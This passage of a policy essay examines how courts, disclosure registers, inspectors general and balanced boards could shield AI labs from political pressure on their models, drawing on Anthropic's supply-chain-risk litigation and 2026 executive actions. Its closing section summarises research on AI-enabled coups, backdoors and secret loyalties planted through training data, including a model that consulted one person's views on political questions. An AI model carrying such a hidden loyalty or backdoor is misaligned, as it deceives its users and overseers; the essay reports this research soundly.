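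A statute can limit court review in less obvious ways. The Export Control Reform Act, the likely basis for the June 2026 directive against Anthropic, exempts decisions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A lab could still claim that an export order violated the Constitution, but it could not use the APA to argue that the order was unreasonable, which is usually easier to prove than a forbidden motive.

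### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Anthropic's suits over its designation as a supply-chain risk are the best evidence of how judges treat a security measure that a lab calls retaliation. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two statutes. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under one of the statutes go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

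Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026). To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same anyway, not just that it could have.

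The evidence of motive was unusually good. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo that the Pentagon's Emil Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. In it, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government also changed its reasons. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, but a week later he no longer made that claim, and the government cited the danger of a poisoned update instead.

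Lin also found, citing *Ralls*, that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. The facts support this finding. Michael's memo wrongly assumed that Anthropic could alter a model already running on military systems. The company could have corrected the mistake in a letter, but it learned the basis for the designation only after filing suit.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, and much of the difference comes from the wording of the two statutes. The statute before Lin defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. The statute before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds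 the Anthropic Ban*, the court held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, and that the statute required no bad motive.

MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. The majority rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly explained the exclusion and allowed Anthropic to contest it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

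The majority had a legitimate concern, since a military that relies on a model needs to know when it will refuse. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. But the Pentagon could have addressed that risk by buying from another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court also relied on instances in which Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

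The reading of "manipulate" is the worrying part for political answers, because every lab shapes its model by training, and on this reading an official need not show that the lab meant harm. The official would still have to connect the model's behaviour to national security and government purchasing. A refusal to praise the president should fail that test, but a refusal to help draft military propaganda might pass.

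Anthropic's victory in California also protects labs less than it seems to. Judge Lin relied on public statements by Amodei and the company, and she did not decide whether the government had discriminated against a viewpoint. A lab that had made no such statements could not simply rely on the same argument if officials punished it for its model's answers.

Lin's injunction covers the first designation, but the second remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive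 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### A delay three days after a quarrel

Suppose Congress has banned viewpoint directives and placed a monitor in each large lab, and the monitors' agency can delay a release over cyber risks. On a Monday, a cabinet secretary complains on television that one lab's model calls a claim by the president false. On Thursday, the agency orders the lab to hold its next model, planned for release the following Tuesday, for 30 days. The lab's monitor says he needs more time to test whether the model can break into computer networks, and cites a classified report.

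The lab first needs something that a court can review. Under the APA, that is usually a final action, meaning one that completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. The agency will say that a pause for testing is only a step towards a decision. Lin's ruling suggests that finality could be hard to predict. She treated Hegseth's social media post barring contractors from dealing with Anthropic as final, but she found no final action by five agencies that had taken steps to comply with Trump's instruction. If the monitor only phoned and asked the lab to wait, the lab would have even less to challenge.

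The lab can easily show standing because it loses sales every day it waits. Standing would be harder to show if the lab had "agreed" to wait, because the agency could then argue that the lab caused its own loss.

The classified report is a bigger obstacle. Under *Ralls*, the lab is entitled to see only the unclassified evidence. A judge can read the rest in private, but she won't know that the lab's software already blocks the attack the report describes. Someone on the lab's side, such as a lawyer with a security clearance, has to see the report to point this out. Secrecy was not a problem in Anthropic's case because the government put its whole record on the public docket.

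The judge will also hesitate to overrule the agency on whether a model is dangerous. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. Published thresholds like those described earlier would make the judge's task easier, because she could check whether a test result exceeded the threshold without having to predict a cyberattack.

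The lab must also prove pretext, and it has much less evidence than Anthropic had. Three days is suspiciously short, but the order mentions only cyber risks, and the secretary who complained may not supervise the agency. Lin distinguished Anthropic's case from one in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, had upheld an executive order against a union's claim of retaliation. That order contained no retaliatory language, and hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points were not enough to defeat it. Officials who learn from these cases will keep retaliatory language out of their orders.

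The lab's best evidence would be that the agency had allowed a rival to release an equally capable model without a similar test. The timing of the agency's internal decisions also matters. If the monitor asked for more time on the Friday before the broadcast, the order should probably stand. If he had approved the model on Wednesday morning and changed his mind after a call from the secretary's office, the lab has a strong case, but it can prove this only if the agency has to record such calls.

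Perhaps the agency acted both because the secretary was angry about the model's politics and because the model could break into networks. Under the usual test, the order survives if the agency would have issued it for the security reason alone. That seems right, since the model is equally dangerous whether or not an official dislikes its politics.

A lab that wins in court may face another order. If a judge sets the first one aside because the agency's reasons were inadequate, the agency can issue a second with better-documented reasons. An injunction against retaliation would help, but the agency would say the next order was also about security. Congress could forbid a second hold on the same model without new evidence and make the agency pay for sales lost to an unlawful hold.

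Even a lab with a winning case may get a ruling too late to help. Anthropic won its first injunction in California only 17 days after suing. The June export-control directive lasted 18 days, so if Anthropic had sued on the first day and won at the same speed, the directive would have ended just one day sooner. In Washington, the court took 28 days to reject Anthropic's emergency motion and decided the case 200 days after filing. At that pace, a 30-day hold would be nearly over before a judge ruled on an emergency motion, and the lab's competitors might have released new models by then.

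### Drafting for speed

Each change below would help the lab in this example. The periods are illustrative.

| Drafting choice | What changes for the lab | Cost in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Any hold longer than 48 hours counts as reviewable, including one the lab agreed to at an official's request | The agency cannot call the delay a preliminary step or a favour | Officials must write down their reasons within two days |
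| The agency sends its unclassified evidence with the order | The lab can correct a technical mistake at once | A few hours, and some risk that the lab leaks the weakness |
| Each lab has two lawyers with security clearances in advance | Someone can answer the classified report | Almost none on the day, but more people know the secret |
| A recent private request about content shifts the burden of proof | The agency must show that it would have issued the same order anyway | Staff must assemble proof while they handle the danger |
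| The order lapses after 7 days unless a judge extends it | The delay is short unless the evidence is good | A judge must assess a dangerous model very quickly |
| The lab gets a hearing before any hold begins | It can release on time if it wins | The model may be public before the judge rules |

Requiring a hearing before an order takes effect would protect labs best, but it is the hardest choice to defend. An agency that learns on a Friday night that a new model can disable hospital networks cannot wait for a hearing on Monday. Even Lin accepted that an emergency can justify acting first and hearing the company afterwards. For ordinary holds, where the model is finished but still inside the lab, a prior hearing is much less risky, provided the lab cannot release the model before the judge decides.

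The clause should shift the burden of proof to the agency only when an official who can influence the order has privately contacted the lab or the agency about the model's answers within perhaps the previous 60 days. If public criticism were enough, a lab whose chatbot regularly annoyed politicians would be permanently protected, because some official would have attacked it in any given month. In the example, the secretary's broadcast would not trigger the clause, but a call from his office to the monitor would. Once the clause applied, the agency would have to produce the test results and comparisons with other models, which it ought to have anyway. A new danger might have no comparison, so the judge should be able to accept a strong test result alone.

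The seven-day limit does the most to match the court's timetable to the lab's, but it also creates the most serious risk, that a dangerous model goes on sale because a judge ran out of time. One way to avoid this is to let the judge extend the hold once, for another seven days, if the agency's evidence appears credible on a first reading. The lab would then lose at most two weeks without a full ruling, though that is still long enough to make a small concession tempting.

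A deadline doesn't help if the lab gives in before any order is issued, for instance after the monitor remarks that the secretary is upset. The ban would make that remark illegal if it amounted to a request, but the lab would have suffered no delay to sue over and would not want to annoy the secretary. An employee could report the remark, but she would have trouble showing an injury of her own unless the lab punished her for reporting it.

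## Disclosure, inspectors general and balanced boards as checks on the monitors

If neither a lab nor its employees will take a monitor's remark to court, someone outside the lab and the monitor's agency has to find out about it and act. Congress could require officials to disclose what they ask of labs, have an inspector general investigate them, or put them under a board with members from both parties. Any of these would probably work against a monitor whose superiors want him to follow the rules. They work less well when the president or his staff want the model changed, because the president controls classification, can dismiss inspectors general and can leave board seats empty.

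### A register of orders and requests

A register would list every order or request that a federal official makes to a lab about its models, including those made by phone or in meetings. Each entry would record the official, the lab, the model, the request, its legal authority, the listed danger behind it and the lab's response. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly called OpenAI's Sam Altman about GPT-5.6. In the entry for that call, Lutnick would have had to cite a legal authority for requiring prior approval or admit that he had none.

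Officials and labs should both file entries, so that each can expose the other's omissions. If an official records a contact with probability *p* and the lab independently records it with probability *r*, the register misses it with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*). If both record 80% of contacts, the register misses only 4%. But in the worst cases they will not decide independently. A lab that softened an answer to speed up a release and the official who welcomed the change both want to hide the conversation. Congress should therefore also let employees and embedded evaluators file entries in confidence, and protect them from retaliation.

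GAO, Congress's audit office, could hold the register and receive entries directly from the labs. The monitor's agency should not hold it, because the register records that agency's own conduct. The statute would have to override any secrecy order or supervisory privilege that might stop a lab from filing. Otherwise officials could silence labs, as bank examiners' confidentiality rules silence banks.

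The periods in this table are illustrative.

| Entry | Who receives the full text | When the public sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Request about a model's political answers | GAO and congressional committees, within 2 days | After 7 days |
| Order to fix, delay or withdraw a model | The same, on the day of the order | Reasons the same day; technical details once the lab has fixed the flaw |
| Informal request to delay or restrict a release | The same, within 2 days | After 7 days |
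| Routine technical contact, such as a warning about a software flaw | GAO, monthly | A count every three months |
| Classified order or request | Cleared staff of the intelligence committees and a designated judge, within 2 days | An unclassified cover sheet after 7 days; the text when secrecy ends |

Government requests about a model's political answers can be published quickly because they seldom have a security reason behind them. Technical contacts need lighter rules, since an official who has just learned of a serious flaw should be able to call the lab without worrying about paperwork.

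Classified entries are the hardest to design. The official could file an unclassified cover sheet giving the date, his office, the lab, the legal authority and whether the request concerned the model's answers. The judge would compare the sheet with the classified text, and the official would have to persuade her to keep the sheet secret too. A president might still claim that his constitutional control over classified information lets him withhold both the sheet and the classified text. Congress could respond by cutting the programme's funding, but it could not easily force him to hand them over.

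A register would also not record cases where a lab adjusts its model before anyone asks. The design would help with these only in that a lab's managers might feel braver if they knew officials had to put any complaints on the record.

### A court opinion that missed its publication date

Surveillance law already includes a disclosure duty of this kind, and the executive appears to have broken it. On 17 March 2026 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews secret surveillance programmes, signed an opinion on searches of Americans' communications. The intelligence director and the attorney general had 180 days, until 13 September, to declassify it or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. They had done neither by 27 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Democratic senators Ron Wyden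 and Adam Schiff accused the administration of hiding "serious abuses" while it sought to renew the surveillance law.

The court had reportedly objected to FBI search filters that let analysts access Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. A government fact sheet published eight days after the opinion put the FBI's compliance at 98.9%, and IBTimes UK reports that none of the seven fact sheets issued that month mentioned the court's findings. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing, which may explain some of the delay but does not obviously explain the missing summary.

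Wyden, who sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned colleagues in April of "major compliance problems". Sending a secret document to Congress can therefore produce an early warning even if the document stays secret. The publication deadline failed because it depended on the officials who had the most reason to miss it. A register would work better if GAO published the unclassified parts automatically, so that officials would have to ask a judge for any delay.

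### Inspectors general

An inspector general works inside a department, investigates its conduct, and reports to both its head and Congress. She can read the department's records and subpoena documents from outside the government. If an agency delayed one lab's model and approved a rival's, she could compare the two files and look for a phone call about politics between the two decisions. A lab that sued over the delay would need the same evidence and might never get it. An inspector general cannot cancel the delay, but her report could help the lab persuade a judge to do so.

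Congress has tried to protect inspectors general from dismissal. According to Law & Crime, it amended the law in 2022 after President Trump removed several in his first term and cited only a loss of confidence. Before dismissing one, a president must now give Congress 30 days' notice and a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons".

On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of his second term, Trump fired 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. They learned of it from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, and their departments then cut off their access to computers and buildings. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them,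 as Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) reports. She reasoned that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm, and that Trump could give notice and fire them again.

The judge postponed ruling on back pay until the Supreme Court had decided a related case, and does not appear to have ruled since. Even if the inspector received back pay, it would not help a lab that had relied on her to investigate.

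Reyes's reasoning limits what notice can achieve, but 30 days would be long enough for an inspector to finish a report on a single delayed model. Congress could bar departments from cutting off the inspector's access during that time and require the inspector to send open files to its committees as soon as notice arrived. It could also state that a dismissal without notice has no effect until the 30 days have passed, which would give a judge a clearer basis for keeping the inspector in the job that long. The government argued before Reyes that the existing limits already violate the president's constitutional power to dismiss officials, and it would make the same argument against stronger ones.

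A president can also choose a friendlier inspector general. Government Executive reports that Trump replaced the acting heads of three inspector general offices, which the law allows if the replacement already works in such an office. One of those replaced was René Rocque at the Education Department, who had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into staff cuts. The report does not establish that her complaint led to her replacement. The Senate has also confirmed Cheryl Mason, a former senior adviser to the veterans secretary, as his department's inspector general. An inspector general who is close to the officials she investigates could do more damage than a vacancy, because people may believe her when she clears them.

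Even so, at least one of the remaining inspectors general has published findings that were awkward for the administration. In October 2025, nine months after the dismissals, the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI office auditing searches of Americans' data was understaffed, and would not conclude that the bureau's problems were "entirely in the past".

Inspectors general also have jurisdiction over particular departments, and the White House has no inspector general. If a presidential aide phones a lab and the Commerce Department then delays the lab's model, the Commerce inspector general could examine the delay but would have trouble investigating the aide.

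### The privacy board and the FTC

A balanced board's membership rules are meant to prevent capture. A party limit stops the president's party from holding every seat, and fixed, overlapping terms stop a new president from replacing everyone at once. Members from the other party may be outvoted, but they can demand documents, publish a dissent and warn Congress. If a board supervised monitors at AI labs, one such member might be enough to expose a request about a model's politics.

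The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which checks whether surveillance programmes follow the rules, was designed as a balanced board. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one active member, a Republican, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that Congress had meant to protect them from dismissal and was entitled to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members’ Dismissal Overturned* (2025).

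An appeals court suspended his ruling six weeks later. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the D.C. Circuit noted that the board's statute contains no language limiting removal, and said that courts infer such limits only for bodies that judge cases. LeBlanc and Felten objected that their removal would leave the board without a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act, but this did not change the result. Their lawyer argued the appeal itself on 17 November 2026 (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). He relied on the fact that Congress had moved the board out of the president's executive office and deleted a clause from its statute. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

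The depleted board's staff still produced a useful report in April 2026, on the same surveillance programme as the secret court opinion. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), the report put FBI compliance with recent search rules at 98.5% and found that searches about Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. It also explained the disputed search filter and how the FBI now records its use. The programme may have improved that much, but a sceptical reader has less reason to trust the favourable conclusions because the board had no Democratic members left to press for harsher ones.

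The FTC also has a party limit, but it gave no protection once the president could remove the minority commissioners. Trump fired both Democratic commissioners in March 2025. When the agency voted 2–0 in 2026 to publish its draft statement on AI accuracy, no Democrat was left to write a dissent. Cooley's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Authority Over Independent Federal Agencies* explains this gap in the law of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which caps one party at three of the five seats but does not require the president to fill the others.

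### *Trump v. Slaughter*

One of the fired commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, sued to get her job back. The law allowed the president to remove her only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump had alleged none of these. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect commissioners like her.

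Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who can answer to voters for how his subordinates use it only if he can dismiss them. He treated the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases against companies and sue them in court as executive. He added that agencies independent of the president often become more subservient to Congress. His argument has some merit, because a commissioner whom nobody can dismiss can also abuse a lab, and voters would have no obvious way to stop her.

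After this ruling, Congress probably cannot protect a commission's members from dismissal if the commission can order labs to fix or delay models. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court said an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties". An order to fix or delay a lab's model easily fits that description.

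The Court left several matters open. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld job protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the bank's distinct history, which an AI agency could hardly claim to share. It did not decide the status of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. It also cited an earlier case that distinguished enforcing the law from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress.

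That last distinction could matter most to an AI overseer. A body that keeps the register, questions officials and reports to Congress does not carry out a mandate against anyone. A monitor that can make a lab open its files is harder to classify, because the Court counted the FTC's investigations of businesses as part of its enforcement work. It would be safest to give the protected body power to watch the monitors and leave inspection of the labs to an executive agency.

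Congress can also protect staff below the top. The law professor Gillian Metzger called the majority's language on the removal of subordinates "extraordinarily broad" and noted that it made no exception for civil servants (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But other precedents still protect civil servants, and lower courts have continued to apply them. In July 2026 a divided appeals court required the CIA and the intelligence director's office to let officers appeal their firings over diversity-related assignments (Lyskawa, 2026, *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*). In October Judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's argument that the civil service law usurps presidential power (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). For now, a career monitor seems harder to dismiss than a commissioner who supervises him.

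### Voting rules that survive the ruling

Slaughter concerned who can be dismissed. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress can still control how a board acts. For example, it could require a quorum or more than a simple majority for a decision.

On a five-seat board where one party may hold at most three seats, the president's party needs at least one vote from another member if an order to delay a model requires four votes. The president can fire the other two members, but then the remaining three cannot issue orders. The statute has to specify four votes, because a rule requiring four-fifths of the *sitting* members would let three loyal members act alone. A president could also fill the other seats with people who belong to no party or who share his views, so the rule works only if the Senate examines nominees' opinions as well as their party registration.

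Such a rule would protect a lab's political answers better than it would protect the public from a dangerous model. A president who disliked regulation could disable the board by dismissing two people. The agency's head should therefore be able to act alone in issuing short-lived emergency orders, so that an empty board could not block a quick response.

Any single member of a board that investigates officials should be able to demand documents or publish a report without a quorum. If the board needs a quorum to do either, the officials it investigates benefit from empty seats. The staff should have a duty to keep publishing the register if no members remain.

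Morgan Lewis (2026) expects lawsuits over the rules on fixed terms and party balance, which a president might attack as limits on whom he can appoint. A voting rule looks safer than a party limit because it regulates what the board does without restricting his choice of members. But requiring four votes offers little protection if his party can hold all five seats.

### Appointment by Congress, courts or professional bodies

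If the president's power to dismiss overseers is the problem, someone else could choose them, though the Constitution limits who can appoint anyone with significant federal power. The president must appoint senior officers with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the president alone, a court or a department head appoint "inferior" officers, who work under a superior.

| Who appoints | What the appointee could do | Main limit |
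|---|---|---|
| President, with Senate consent | Order labs to fix or delay models | The president can dismiss her at will |
| Department head | Inspect labs under supervision | Courts have not settled whether the president can dismiss her directly |
| A court | Investigate a suspected abuse by officials | The same uncertainty about dismissal |
| Congress | Keep the register, question officials and report | She cannot enforce the law against labs |
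| Professional body | Recommend candidates, or choose private evaluators | It cannot appoint federal officers |

Congress's authority is clearest if it wants only information. GAO is already part of the legislative branch. The president nominates its head from names a congressional commission recommends, but only Congress can remove him. The drawback is that a committee chairman who thinks models are too "woke" could use the register's staff to question labs about their training, so the register should also record requests from members of Congress.

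Courts have appointed investigators before. A panel of judges chose the independent counsels who once investigated senior officials, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). A judge could similarly appoint someone to find out whether an official had issued a viewpoint directive. The investigator's protection from dismissal would now be doubtful, because the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may allow the president to remove such officers directly. Judges would also make poor managers of routine oversight, since they know little about AI models and may later have to rule on the appointee's work.

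A professional body, such as a society of computer scientists, could nominate experts, but a president could ignore its list unless the law bound him to it, and he could challenge such a law. The body has more freedom to choose private evaluators, because they hold no federal office and cannot give orders. Letting it choose them removes the president from the decision but brings back the complaint that evaluators all belong to the same camp.

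### CAISSI moves towards the White House

The Commerce Department's AI testing unit, CAISI, has had little of this protection. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what Britain spends on its equivalent, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since.

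CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. No public explanation appears to have followed. The centre had published its test results on Chinese models in some detail, so outsiders lost a useful way to check its methods. They would also find it harder to notice a change in those methods, such as a switch from testing for Chinese talking points to testing for domestic ones.

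Control over the staff is also shifting. CNA, citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, its science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that CAISSI staff had been told to report informally to a White House office.

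A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce had shown that CAISSI's leadership needed to be closer to decisions on AI. That is plausible after the government's disjointed interventions in June. Some people the Associated Press consulted also think that proximity to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and money. It has $10 million and might need both, because an independent testing office will not catch many dangerous models if it cannot afford enough tests or if decision-makers ignore it.

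Critics quoted in the same report worry that officials will alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. The move could also hurt a lab that the White House dislikes, because the aides who discuss a model's release would have direct access to its testers. If a tester told them informally that the model seemed hostile to the president, nobody outside the building would know. The Commerce Department's inspector general might also lose authority over the three officials, depending on whether they remained department employees.

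CAISSI could gain influence without giving up control of its tests. It could send its results to the White House and Congress on the same day and publish an unclassified version soon afterwards, while Commerce continued to handle hiring, pay and the choice of tests. Congress could fund the centre through a separate budget line. White House aides would still learn quickly about a dangerous model, but would find it harder to change the result before anyone else saw it.

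### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for artificial intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and Office of Personnel Management director Scott Kupor, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

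Trump assigned the Force to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI. It will also handle the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The announcement does not mention models' political answers, and no public evidence suggests that the Force has asked a lab to change any.

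The Force's membership still matters because it combines powers that a careful statute would separate. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, which can supply secret reasons for treating a model as dangerous. Ferguson's agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over security while it considers whether ideological steering deceives consumers. Michael influences what the Pentagon buys and has objected to the values in Claude. A lab that meets the Force about a cyber risk is therefore also meeting people who can act on its model's politics, and it may not know which role they are speaking in.

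Kupor's connection to the problem is less obvious. His office manages personnel policy for the civil service, including the career staff who might serve as monitors. He may be in the group simply to recruit engineers, whom the government badly needs. But his membership means that a monitor might have to criticise a group that includes the official responsible for federal employment rules.

Each leader's home agency has an inspector general, but none of them has clear authority over a group that reports to the White House. After the Senate confirmed Clayton in July, he was also one of the two officials responsible for publishing the overdue surveillance opinion. If the law let the intelligence director decide when to release classified register entries, he would decide whether to reveal his own group's requests.

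Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the appointments of Clayton and Michael present model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. Some secrecy is unavoidable when a model can attack computer networks, but it is much harder to justify for a conversation about whether a chatbot treats the president fairly.

A single coordinating body could still help labs by replacing contradictory requests with one answer from a named person. Congress could keep that benefit by treating the Force as one office in the register. If Ferguson privately complained about a model's answers and Commerce delayed the model a week later, the two entries would appear together, and the burden of proof could shift to the government even though different departments had acted. The Force should also hold separate meetings on release decisions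 and consumer protection, with no FTC official at the release meetings. This would stop participants from raising a model's politics with a lab while discussing the model's release, although they could still talk to one another afterwards.

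## How much oversight strength to trade for protection against political control

Separate meetings, supermajority votes and court deadlines make it harder for officials to bully a lab, but they can also make it harder to stop a dangerous model. People who worry most about catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control, have to decide how much oversight strength to give up for protection against political pressure. They disagree about how close the danger is and whether a government that gains power over AI labs will ever give it back.

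The administration will soon have to take a position too. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, said on 17 October that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His group is considering mandatory incident reports from AI developers. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing AI, so its recommendations are due around 1 February 2027.

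### Act now, refuse, or start with access

Some advocates would accept strong government authority now and fix its flaws later. If a life is worth $1 million, they argue, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a billion people is worth $1 trillion, far more than testing AI models would cost. Even a law that soon goes out of date protects people in the meantime. thezvi gives a reason not to wait for a better law: when capabilities grow exponentially, regulators can only act too early or too late.

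Few prominent people hold this view in its pure form. Amodei would pair his proposed power to block models with protections against political favouritism. In *Locked Down*, an essay on the security services' growing role in AI policy, Leicht wants Congress to pass "minimally viable legislation" soon. He admits that a slower bill might be better drafted, but he favours speed partly to restrain the government, because he expects the executive to gather more power while Congress waits.

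Others would not give the government this authority. The essay *AI Regulation is Unsafe* argues from the example of the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies review the environmental effects of projects. The law has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and for highways but not for high-speed rail. Established industries won those exemptions because they are organised, while the people who would benefit from cleaner energy are scattered or not yet born. The essay warns that many AI safety proposals also rely on permits, and argues that people can believe in existential risk without supporting more government influence over AI.

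The environmental example is a good one because the law, besides wasting money, obstructed some of the projects its supporters would have wanted most. But it is weak evidence about what happens if Congress does nothing, and in 2026 officials restricted models even without a permit law. A more moderate position, close to Juan Londoño's, would reject only authority that lacks criteria, published reasons and an appeal.

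A third group would start by giving officials access to information. Fist and colleagues want Congress to require labs to disclose their risk management, serious incidents and "model behavior specifications", the documents that describe the values a lab trains its model to follow. They would also protect whistleblowers. If a lab rewrote its specification after a meeting with officials, outsiders could compare the two versions. Officials would gain the authority to order or block a lab's actions only after they had shown restraint in using the information.

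That last condition goes beyond the proposal by Fist and colleagues, which would set thresholds for dangerous automated AI research in advance and add stronger measures when a lab crossed one. Their proposal and Amodei's move from disclosure to blocking powers both tie authority to the danger rather than to officials' behaviour. The danger could easily arrive before officials have built up any record.

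A clean record would also be weaker evidence of good conduct than it seems. Suppose a register shows 100 contacts between officials and labs and no improper requests. The true rate of improper requests could still be 3%, since at that rate 100 contacts would include no improper requests about one time in twenty. The contacts are not independent either, because they all happen under one president, and the next president may behave differently.

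### Political control as a safety risk

Even people who worry most about catastrophe have a reason to care about censorship. In *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, Davidson and colleagues (2025) argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country, even an established democracy. They consider this risk about as important as the risk that AI systems take over by themselves.

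Today, anyone who wants to seize power needs soldiers and civil servants to carry out orders. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says probably prevented something worse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could weaken this check:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
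- Someone could train a model to serve him secretly, and the model could pass that loyalty on to the systems it helps to build.
- A few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for cyberattack, weapons design or political strategy.

Making a lab's AI safe in the usual sense would not solve this problem, because an AI that does exactly what its user wants is dangerous if the user is planning a coup.

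The connection to a chatbot's political answers is looser. In *Conflict of Interest*, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe three kinds of hidden objective in a model: a systematic ideological bias, a backdoor activated by a particular trigger, and a secret loyalty. A lab can create any of them by changing the model's training data. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power* points out that control of information has often helped leaders weaken democracies or stage coups, because voters who understand their own interests seldom give a would-be autocrat a majority.

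A model that flatters the president is much less dangerous than one that helps him stay in office illegally, and most political pressure would probably stop at flattery. The greater concern is that a lab that has already made small, secret changes for an official will find it harder to refuse a larger one.

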